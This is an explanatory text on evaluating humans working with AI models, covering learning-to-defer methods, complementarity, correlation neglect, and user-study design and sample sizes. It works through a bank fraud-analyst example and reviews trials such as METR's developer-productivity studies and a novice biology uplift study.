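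Using the same people throughout reduces noise, since a slow reader is slow with every model. But people get faster with practice, and the algorithm tends to test more promising models later, so response times could fall during a search for either reason. To measure the effect of practice, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became about 2 seconds faster, a small change compared with the differences between models, but one person is too few to draw a firm conclusion. A developer could also retest an early model at the end of the search to see whether people had become faster with it too.

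Hilgard and colleagues avoided the practice problem in their loan experiment by recruiting new people for each round. However, their method assumes that the way people decide stays fixed or has already settled. Analysts who saw the same kind of display every day might learn to read it differently, so a display trained on newcomers might then suit them badly.

Services with many users can measure effects much more precisely. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) used data from an online tutoring system that had assigned help at random after wrong answers. For one question, a hint and a vocabulary note were both relevant, yet students did worse with either than with no help. An expert reviewing the material would probably have approved both. The bank's few analysts could not supply enough data to detect effects this small.

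### Whether speed measures understanding

The human-interpretability score measures only how long people take, so a tree that people quickly misread would score well. This was not a serious problem in the experiments, where participants predicted the models' outputs with over 85% accuracy. A developer could easily add the error rate to the score.

The larger difficulty is that people can predict a model's output without being able to use it well. A tree that approves every payment is the easiest to predict, and because fraud is rare, it would also pass almost any accuracy threshold. The search would therefore select it even though it catches no fraud. Lage and colleagues balanced the categories in most of their datasets, which prevents this failure. But even with a sensible tree, the analyst can predict that it will decline a payment without knowing whether that decision is right.

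Response time is therefore also a proxy, although it is measured in people. Lage and colleagues chose it for cases where nobody has yet defined the user's task, and suggested replacing it with a measure such as how well people detect errors or make decisions with the model. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a model's output can be predicted, but gives the test to a language model instead of people, because the aim is to build models that AI agents can read.

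Researchers who measure people's decisions must still choose which decisions to count. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used data from 142 people to train models to select when to show a recommendation, an explanation or neither in a task about prescribing exercise. They trained some models to improve immediate accuracy and others to help people learn the task, then tested them with 316 people and again with 964.

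The versions trained for accuracy improved accuracy in both experiments. Those trained for learning taught people more than the accuracy versions did only in the first experiment, and only among people less inclined to effortful thinking. The researchers suggest that learning gives a weaker training signal, and that none of the available kinds of help reliably produced learning. If the bank wants analysts who can recognise new kinds of fraud without the model, it would have to test them on payments with the model switched off.

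## Training a model to complement its user

Measuring how people perform also shows which cases they get wrong without a model. Developers can train the model to do well on those cases, even if this makes it worse on others. The aim is complementarity, which means that the person and the model together perform better than either does alone. If a bank's analyst improves from 70% to 80% accuracy with a model that reaches 90% by itself, the model has helped her, but the bank would make fewer mistakes by leaving the decisions to the model.

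### Why the most accurate model may not make the best team

Suppose card purchases and bank transfers are equally common, and the bank can choose between two models:

| Who decides | Card purchases | Transfers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Model X alone | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Model Y alone | 70% | 92% | 81% |
| Analyst for purchases, X for transfers | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
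| Analyst for purchases, Y for transfers | 95% | 92% | 93.5% |

X is more accurate than Y, but the analyst and Y perform better together than the analyst and X do. Y's poor results on card purchases do no harm if the analyst handles all of those purchases.

Y's advantage depends heavily on how payments are routed. Suppose a fraction *q* of each type goes to the person or the model, whichever is better at that type, and the rest to the other. The team with X is then right about 75 + 12.5*q* per cent of payments, and the team with Y about 65 + 28.5*q* per cent. Y makes the better team only if *q* is above 0.625, and its team beats X working alone only if *q* is above about 0.70. A specialised model can therefore raise the accuracy the team could achieve, but also increase the accuracy lost to bad routing.

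### How often people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

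The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This explanation fits the pattern, but comparing separate experiments can't confirm it.

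Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average loss is therefore mostly evidence about giving people advice. It provides little evidence about dividing the work, as when a bank sends card purchases to an analyst and transfers to a model.

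In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer synthesis covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Results on both comparisons were better when the person and the AI divided some of the work between them. The researchers call this finding exploratory, since tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process.

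The two syntheses share almost no studies, so the shortfall is unlikely to be specific to older AI. Both may slightly exaggerate it, because the better of two measured averages is often the one that benefited from luck.

### Learning when to hand over a case

*Learning to defer* trains a model together with a rule that hands some cases to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) from rejection learning, in which a model can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The penalty is the same no matter who answers instead. In their example, a model is unreliable at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

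Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the goal as a *system loss*:

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ *ℓ*(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + *ℓ*_exp(*x*, *y*, *m*) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ].

Here *h* is the classifier, *m* is the person's answer, and *r* is the rule, which equals 1 when it hands over the case. The term 1{…} is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each case adds either the cost of the model's decision or the cost of the person's. If every mistake costs the same and the person's time is free, the best rule hands over a case when

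P(the person is right | *x*) ≥ the model's highest possible chance of being right on *x*.

Developers can also account for the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) assigns a fixed penalty of *β* to handing over a case, plus *α* if the person is wrong. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.05, the bank would hand over a payment only if the analyst's chance of being right was at least five percentage points higher than the model's.

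A developer can't easily minimise the system loss directly. A count of mistakes changes in jumps, so a small adjustment to the parameters usually leaves it unchanged and gives the training algorithm no direction. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smoother formula that stands in for the real one. They add "hand over" to the list of possible answers and train the model to minimise

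−log *p*_y − 1{*m* = *y*} log *p*_defer,

where *p*_y is the probability the model gives to the correct answer and *p*_defer the probability it gives to handing over. If the person got a training example wrong, only the correct answer lowers the loss. If the person got it right, handing over lowers it too.

This surrogate is *consistent*, meaning that with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the system loss. Suppose 80% of payments of a certain kind are fraudulent, and the analyst is right about 90% of them. The surrogate is lowest when the model's probabilities for "fraud", "genuine" and "hand over" are in the ratio 0.8 : 0.2 : 0.9, or about 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. "Hand over" has the highest probability, so the analyst gets the payment. If she were right only 70% of the time, the probabilities would be about 0.47, 0.12 and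 0.41, and the model would answer "fraud" itself.

Consistency is a weaker guarantee for real models, which have limited data and can't represent every possible rule. A simpler method trains a classifier, separately trains a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compares their confidence. This method is also consistent, but Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail. Suppose the cases fall into two groups, and the person is always right about the larger one. A classifier that can only draw a straight line, when trained on both groups, fits neither. It would do better to fit only the smaller group.

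In 200 simulated problems of this kind, the method beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only with a setting that stopped the model from learning to answer cases the person already got right. The gain came from this specialisation, which the consistency proof doesn't guarantee. With the surrogate that the proof covers, the method only matched separate training.

Another test used the human votes that Peterson and colleagues had collected on small photographs. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person by drawing one vote at random for each image, which was right about 95.2% of the time. Their system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for separate training. However, it passed 48% of the images to the simulated person, while separate training passed 21%, so the extra 1.2 points required more than twice as much human work. The advantage was larger when data were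 scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who could recognise half of the categories, their system was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

Combining a fair person with a model can also produce decisions that are less fair than either would make alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged when they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated person, but 0.45 for the two combined by separate training. Mozannar and Sontag's method did not reduce the gap significantly, so a bank would need to check the combined decisions for bias, as well as the analyst's and the model's.

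### Training for the team's results

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, also trained a model together with a rule for consulting a person. One version of their method minimises

*ℓ*(*y*, *q* · *a* + (1 − *q*) · *p*) + *cq*,

where *a* is the person's answer, *p* the model's prediction, *c* the cost of asking and *q* a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly the system leans towards asking. When *q* is close to 1, the model's prediction hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on the cases the model will have to handle itself.

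The researchers compared joint training with training the model first and the consultation rule afterwards, measuring the total loss from mistakes and consultations. In classifying galaxies, joint training reduced this loss by 39% on average for a very simple model and about 9% for larger ones. In detecting breast cancer in tissue samples, the average reductions were 4.5% for the simple model and under 2% for the larger ones. A model with enough capacity to learn the whole task benefits less from specialising. Joint training helped more when a missed cancer was penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm.

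In the cancer data, more than two-thirds of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing a tenth of the images. Joint training made the model specialise in that group, cutting its error rate there from 29% to zero but increasing it in another group where the pathologists were almost always right. This trade was intended, but it reduced the total loss by only 2%. The first group contained only about 13 of the 127 images, and the researchers replayed answers that pathologists had already given, so no pathologist worked with the system.

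In these systems the program decides when to involve a person. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, considered a user who sees the model's advice and decides whether to accept it or solve the case herself. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs *β*, and solving the case costs *λ* in time and effort. If she is right with probability *a* when she works alone, she should accept the advice when the model's confidence is at least

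*a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

In the main experiments, *a* was 1, *β* was 1 and *λ* was 0.5, so the threshold was 0.75. Below that threshold, the user ignores the advice, so the accuracy of the advice makes no difference. The researchers trained models to maximise the team's expected score and compared them with models trained for accuracy in the usual way.

For predicting deaths in hospital, the new linear model was slightly less accurate (87.7% instead of 88.1%), and its expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the score that the decisions would actually have received fell from 0.800 to 0.765. This second score fell on all four real datasets, with both linear models and small neural networks. The expected score rises when the model becomes more confident in a correct answer, even if the user would have accepted that answer anyway, so it can rise without any decision improving.

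On credit-risk data, the new linear model had low confidence in every prediction, so the user would have solved every case alone. That would have given a score of 0.500, compared with 0.575 with advice from the ordinary model. Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively for better linear models on two-feature versions of the data. On the real data, the largest improvement in the actual score was 0.007. Their argument that the most accurate model need not be the best teammate is sound, but these experiments, which involved no human participants, give little reason to expect a large benefit on ordinary tasks.

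### When advice repeats what the person already knows

A user may also misjudge how much new information the model's advice contains. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds of fraud. The payment was made at a foreign shop, which triples the odds, but a note about the customer's holiday cuts them to a quarter. Her odds are now 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 to 1, or 43%, and she is inclined to approve. The model then reports odds of 3 to 1, based only on the foreign shop. If she treats this as new evidence, she counts the foreign shop twice, multiplying her odds by 3 again to get 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and declines the payment.

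Economists call this *correlation neglect*. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, built a mathematical model of it. The person and the AI each see some of the available clues. The *overlap*, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person's behaviour depends on her awareness of the overlap and on her trust, *β*, which is the weight she gives the AI's evidence compared with the weight she should give it. If she ignores the overlap completely, she decides by the sign of

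*ℓ*_H + *β* *ℓ*_A,

where *ℓ*_H and *ℓ*_A are the logarithms of the odds implied by her own evidence and the AI's. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, as the analyst did.

Advice can then make her less accurate only if *λ* is greater than 1 − *β*/2. For a person who is right 76% of the time alone and ignores overlap completely, the formulas in the paper give these ranges for the AI's own accuracy:

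| Overlap | Trust | Advice makes the person worse | Person with advice is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Never | Below 82% | Above 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 | Never | Below 80% | Above 80% |
| 90% | 1 | Below 74% | 74–77% | Above 77% |
| 90% | 0.5 | Below 71% | 71–77% | Above 77% |

Raising a person's trust in an AI helps her benefit from a strong AI's advice, but it also makes her more vulnerable to a weak one that repeats what she knows. At 90% overlap, the AI in this model can't get much above 77% accuracy, because the person also has nearly all of its clues.

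If the AI's accuracy stays the same, less overlap makes the team more accurate. Kong and colleagues conclude that developers should train AI to supply what people miss, which is the reasoning behind model Y. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT News article, describes another use. A radiologist might take the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis, so the interface could show the AI's uncertainty and prompt her to look for other evidence.

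To test the framework, the researchers used ChatBench, an existing dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw an AI's response and answered again. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o achieved alone. Workers with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b reached 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% that model achieved alone.

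The workers' main problem was that they trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only about 28.5% of the weight it deserved. The researchers simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right when worker and AI disagreed. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

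These data barely test the claim that repeated evidence does harm. At a trust of 0.285, advice could make people perform worse only if the overlap were above about 86%, but the researchers estimated overlaps of 13% for Llama and 7% for GPT-4o. They also rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap completely. Earlier experiments on how people form beliefs support correlation neglect, and the mathematics shows how it could harm a team. A direct test would need tasks where the person and the AI share most of their evidence, as might happen when an analyst and a fraud model both look at the same payment details.

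### Whether skill stays the same and people follow the routing

Learning-to-defer methods normally assume that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the system sends them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found reason to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They first showed that three common methods hand over a disproportionate share of cases from rare categories. On chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods handed over 10% of all images but 38–48% of those showing a collapsed lung. The person may then see a very different mix of cases from that in the training data.

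The researchers next asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 10%. People who saw the even mix were right 75% of the time, compared with 65% and 66% for the other two groups. The drop in accuracy was in the category they saw more often. For example, people recognised 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix but 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

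This is the opposite of what happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare items. The participants may have expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the uneven groups, the longer people had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, but did not test this. Their participants were online workers who received no feedback. Experienced analysts who know their queue might do better.

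Staff turnover is another problem. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out that much of this research assumes the same expert works with the system during training and afterwards. The paper instead summarises each expert from a few examples that the expert has answered, so a bank could adapt the routing to a new analyst after she had labelled a few payments.

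People may also not follow the routing. If the model only advises, the analyst can override it on transfers, where it is better than she is, and trust it on purchases, where she is better. If she sees the model's predictions for the payments it hands to her, they may influence her decisions. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this happened. The bank could avoid both problems by sending her only the payments she should decide and hiding the model's predictions. But she would then see the kind of selected queue that lowered accuracy in the galaxy experiment. The bank should therefore measure her accuracy on the payments the system actually sends her and retrain the routing on those results.

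### Whether people still add something as models improve

Recent average results favour leaving more decisions to AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, people working with generative AI did worse on average than the better of people alone and AI alone, and in ChatBench even the simulated rule for using GPT-4o's advice did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. Both models tested in ChatBench are now several generations old, so people would probably add less to a current model on the same questions.

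*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group as Kong's, explains why this could become more common. In its model, the benefit of advice is the value of its new information minus the loss from using it badly. If AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, AI alone eventually does best in the model.

But that conclusion depends on people not learning, and most experiments gave them little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had not told participants whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better team results. When participants received feedback, AI explanations were associated with teams doing better than either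 the person or the AI alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with teams doing worse than the better of the two. These comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Kong's framework also provides a mathematical argument for keeping human input. In it, a person who weighs all the evidence correctly never makes the team worse than the AI, and makes it better unless the AI already has all of her evidence. Her evidence can be valuable even if she is bad at combining it with the AI's. According to a preprint of the reanalysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), gains are well documented when a statistical method combines independent judgements from people and AI. The bank could ask the analyst for her own estimate before she sees the score, then combine the two with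 a formula tested on past payments.

People can also add something by choosing from options that an AI has narrowed down, as they did in the wildfire game that Straitouri and colleagues studied.

On multiple-choice questions, the person and the AI are given the same text, so a better model leaves the person with less to add. But a fraud analyst who can phone a customer has evidence the model lacks, and a more accurate model won't change that unless it also gets access to what customers say.

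## Testing a system with real people

An analyst may have knowledge that the model lacks, but the bank still has to find out whether she makes better decisions with the model than without it. This requires a *user study*, an experiment that measures what people do with a system. The most realistic studies are expensive, so researchers often run simpler ones, which support weaker conclusions.

### Three levels of evaluation

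Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations into three levels. They were writing about explanations, but the same levels apply to any system that is meant to help people:

| Level | Who does what | Example at the bank | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Analysts review payments with and without the model's alerts, and the bank adds up the losses | The alerts help these analysts with this work |
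| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simpler task | Online workers read an alert and say what the model would decide | People can follow the alerts |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and a program computes a proxy | A program counts the words in each alert | The alerts are short |

At the first level, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's help with help from another person. If analysts do better with the model's alerts than without them, but better still with a senior colleague's notes, the alerts could be improved. Experts can also do a shortened version of their task, which makes them easier to recruit.

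The second level suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow when they have little time. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. None of these tasks shows whether the explanations would help analysts reduce the bank's losses.

A proxy supports a conclusion about people only if earlier studies have linked it to how people perform. Researchers who report shorter decision trees, for example, assume that somebody has already shown that shorter trees help. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept proxies when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical.

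They proposed collecting the missing links in a large table, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's results in the cells. A program could then use patterns in the table to predict which method would suit a new task. They suspected that tasks with similar time limits and users of similar expertise would need similar explanations. A nurse checking for an error at the bedside and a moderator judging a post both have to decide one case quickly, whereas a scientist may study a model's output for hours. But every cell would need its own application-grounded study, so the table would be very expensive to fill.

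Tests without people are useful alongside user studies. In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018) reviewed 19 papers on systems that learn from their users and argued for testing both the algorithm and the people. In one of the papers, people made fewer errors when the system learned from their ordinary corrections to a data table than when they gave it explicit feedback. The researchers couldn't easily tell whether the explicit feedback itself was worse or people had struggled with the screen for entering it. Giving both kinds of feedback directly to the algorithm would have helped them tell. Some of the studies were also very small, including one that compared two video search tools with three participants and five clips.

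### Designing a trial

To test its fraud model at the first level, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the main outcome and the analysis before collecting any data. The outcome might be the total cost of wrong decisions, with fixed prices for a missed fraud and a false alarm. If the bank instead compared 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it should expect one of them to look significant by chance.
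2. Draw payments at random from the queue the analysts normally work on, using cases where the bank has since learned the truth.
3. Compare the analyst alone, the model alone and the two together. The model alone needs no participants, and without it the bank can't test for complementarity.
4. Assign analysts or payments to the conditions at random, so that the hard payments don't all end up in one of them.
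5. Calculate how many decisions and people the trial needs.
6. Record how long each decision took, whether the model's advice was right and whether the analyst followed it.

The last step matters because two systems can produce the same accuracy in different ways. Suppose the bank tests two displays of the same advice, and the model is right about 80% of payments:

| | Analysts follow right advice | Analysts follow wrong advice | Their accuracy | Their accuracy if the model falls to 60% |
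|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 90% | 80% | 76% | 62% |
| Display B | 80% | 40% | 76% | 72% |

A trial that recorded only accuracy would show no difference. But analysts with display A accept most of the model's mistakes, so they would do much worse if fraudsters changed their methods and the model became less accurate. The last column assumes that analysts would keep following advice at the same rates. They might become more sceptical after a run of bad advice, but only if they found out it was bad.

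### How many people a trial needs

Suppose analysts are right about 70% of payments without the model, and the bank wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the *power* of the trial) of detecting the rise if it is real. With accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of decisions needed in each condition is about

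*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent, as if a different person made each one. In practice, a good analyst is right more often than a poor one, so 20 decisions by one person contain less information than 20 decisions by 20 people. The *intra-class correlation*, *ρ*, measures how alike one person's results are. If each person makes *m* decisions, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many decisions as the formula gives. With *m* at 20 and *ρ* at 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many, or about 3,600 decisions, so the bank would need about 180 people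 per condition.

Having each person make more decisions does little to reduce the number of people needed. With 100 decisions each, the bank would still need about 136 people, and it would need at least 125 however many decisions each person made.

The bank could do much better by having every analyst work both with and without the model, so that each is compared with herself. If the model helped everyone equally, about 57 analysts would be enough, each making 20 decisions with the model and 20 without it. The bank would have to randomise the order, because people get faster with practice and may remember what they learned from the model.

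Even 57 people is more than most banks have on their fraud teams, and the Feedzai study had only three analysts. Three people could supply enough decisions by making about 375 in each condition, but the bank would learn only about those three. Similarly, if everybody judges the same 20 payments, the bank learns a lot about those 20 but little about the thousands it will see next month.

### Medical advice and laboratory work

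These trials cost far more than running a model on a set of test questions, but they can be worth the money because several large trials have found that test scores don't reliably predict how well people will do with the model.

Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. According to a summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), those who could consult one of three language models were no better than a control group at deciding what care was appropriate, and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The models did well when they answered alone. People often left out information the model needed, and had trouble using its suggestions. Test questions usually contain all the relevant facts, so they don't measure whether a patient can work out which ones to mention.

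The participants were realistic users of a medical chatbot, but they weren't ill. Somebody in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too worried to describe it well, so the trial can't show exactly how patients would fare. Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will benefit from using a language model either. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the same summary, 50 doctors reasoned no better with a language model than with their usual resources, although the model performed strongly alone.

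*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually long trial. Language models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, which had raised fears that the models might help amateurs make dangerous viruses. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, resembled parts of the work of making a virus. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could use both the internet and the leading models from three companies. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

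The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The confidence interval for the success rate with models, relative to the control group's, runs from about a quarter to more than two and a half times.

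Hong and colleagues planned the trial properly, but their assumptions were optimistic. They expected success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted rates that were too high, 12% and 27%. By the formula above, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group. A larger pilot study might have revealed how hard the tasks were before the researchers set the trial's size.

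Less demanding measures suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose some of these analyses after seeing how few people had finished, so the results are more useful for planning the next trial than for proving an effect.

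The trial also shows why written tests may have overestimated the models' usefulness. Experts write the questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. For instance, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences. Participants who used the models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

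### METR's trials with software developers

Experienced professionals know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they might be expected to benefit more. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 people who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for the task. The researchers measured

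*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers predicted −24%, and after the trial they believed the figure had been −20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted −39% and −38%. The measured figure was +19%, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so the developers were slower when they could use AI.

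The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests that AI added little to what they already knew, but the trial was too small to establish the causes.

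The conclusion depended on the outcome measured. When they could use AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. A researcher who measured productivity in lines of code could have concluded that AI made them more productive. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI, then measuring how long it took to complete.

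Other trials had found that AI saved time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. An earlier experiment found that AI cut the time people took to build a very basic web server by 56%. As Becker and colleagues point out, few developers do such work for a living, and AI models' training data probably included many similar programs. Building the web server is a simplified task of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim put at their second level, and the result is weak evidence of how AI affects experts maintaining a million lines of familiar code. METR's result, in turn, does not apply to beginners or to new projects.

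METR repeated the trial in late 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. As METR (2026) reported in February, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part.

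A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. She submits only the nine, because she dreads having to do the tenth by hand. The trial would show no saving, although AI would cut her total time from 38 hours to 20. Random assignment can't correct this, because she chose the tasks before they were assigned.

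Surveys avoid this problem, but respondents may misjudge how much AI helps them, as participants did in the first trial. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as building an elaborate display of their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may favour those with strong opinions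 about AI.

In METR's November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), nobody had to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. But the design measures the difference between two models, not the benefit of using AI at all, and a single task may happen to suit one of them.

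The bank could use the same design if its analysts refused to work without a fraud model. Randomly assigning them to the current model or its replacement would show which one to keep, but not whether the analysts needed a model at all.

### Evaluating whole conversations

Most tests of language models score one answer to one question. Ziems and colleagues argue that such fixed measures and leaderboard rankings are no longer enough to understand systems that people use in so many ways. In an *interactive evaluation*, people work with the model for as long as they like, and researchers examine the exchange as well as the result.

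*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduces HALIE, a framework for testing language models with real users. Researchers using it choose whether to measure the final output or the process, whether to ask the user or an outside judge, and whether to measure quality or what people like. A standard test covers only one of the eight combinations, an outside judgement of the final output's quality.

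Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 records of people using four language models for five tasks. In the quiz task, 342 online workers answered half of the questions with a model's help and half without. TextBabbage, a small model, was the least accurate of the four at answering nutrition questions on its own, but the people who used it answered them most accurately. A developer who chose by test score would have rejected it. However, each subject had only six questions, so one or two unusual questions could have produced the reversal. The researchers say that such cases were a minority, and that one model, TextDavinci, was clearly the best assistant over the whole quiz.

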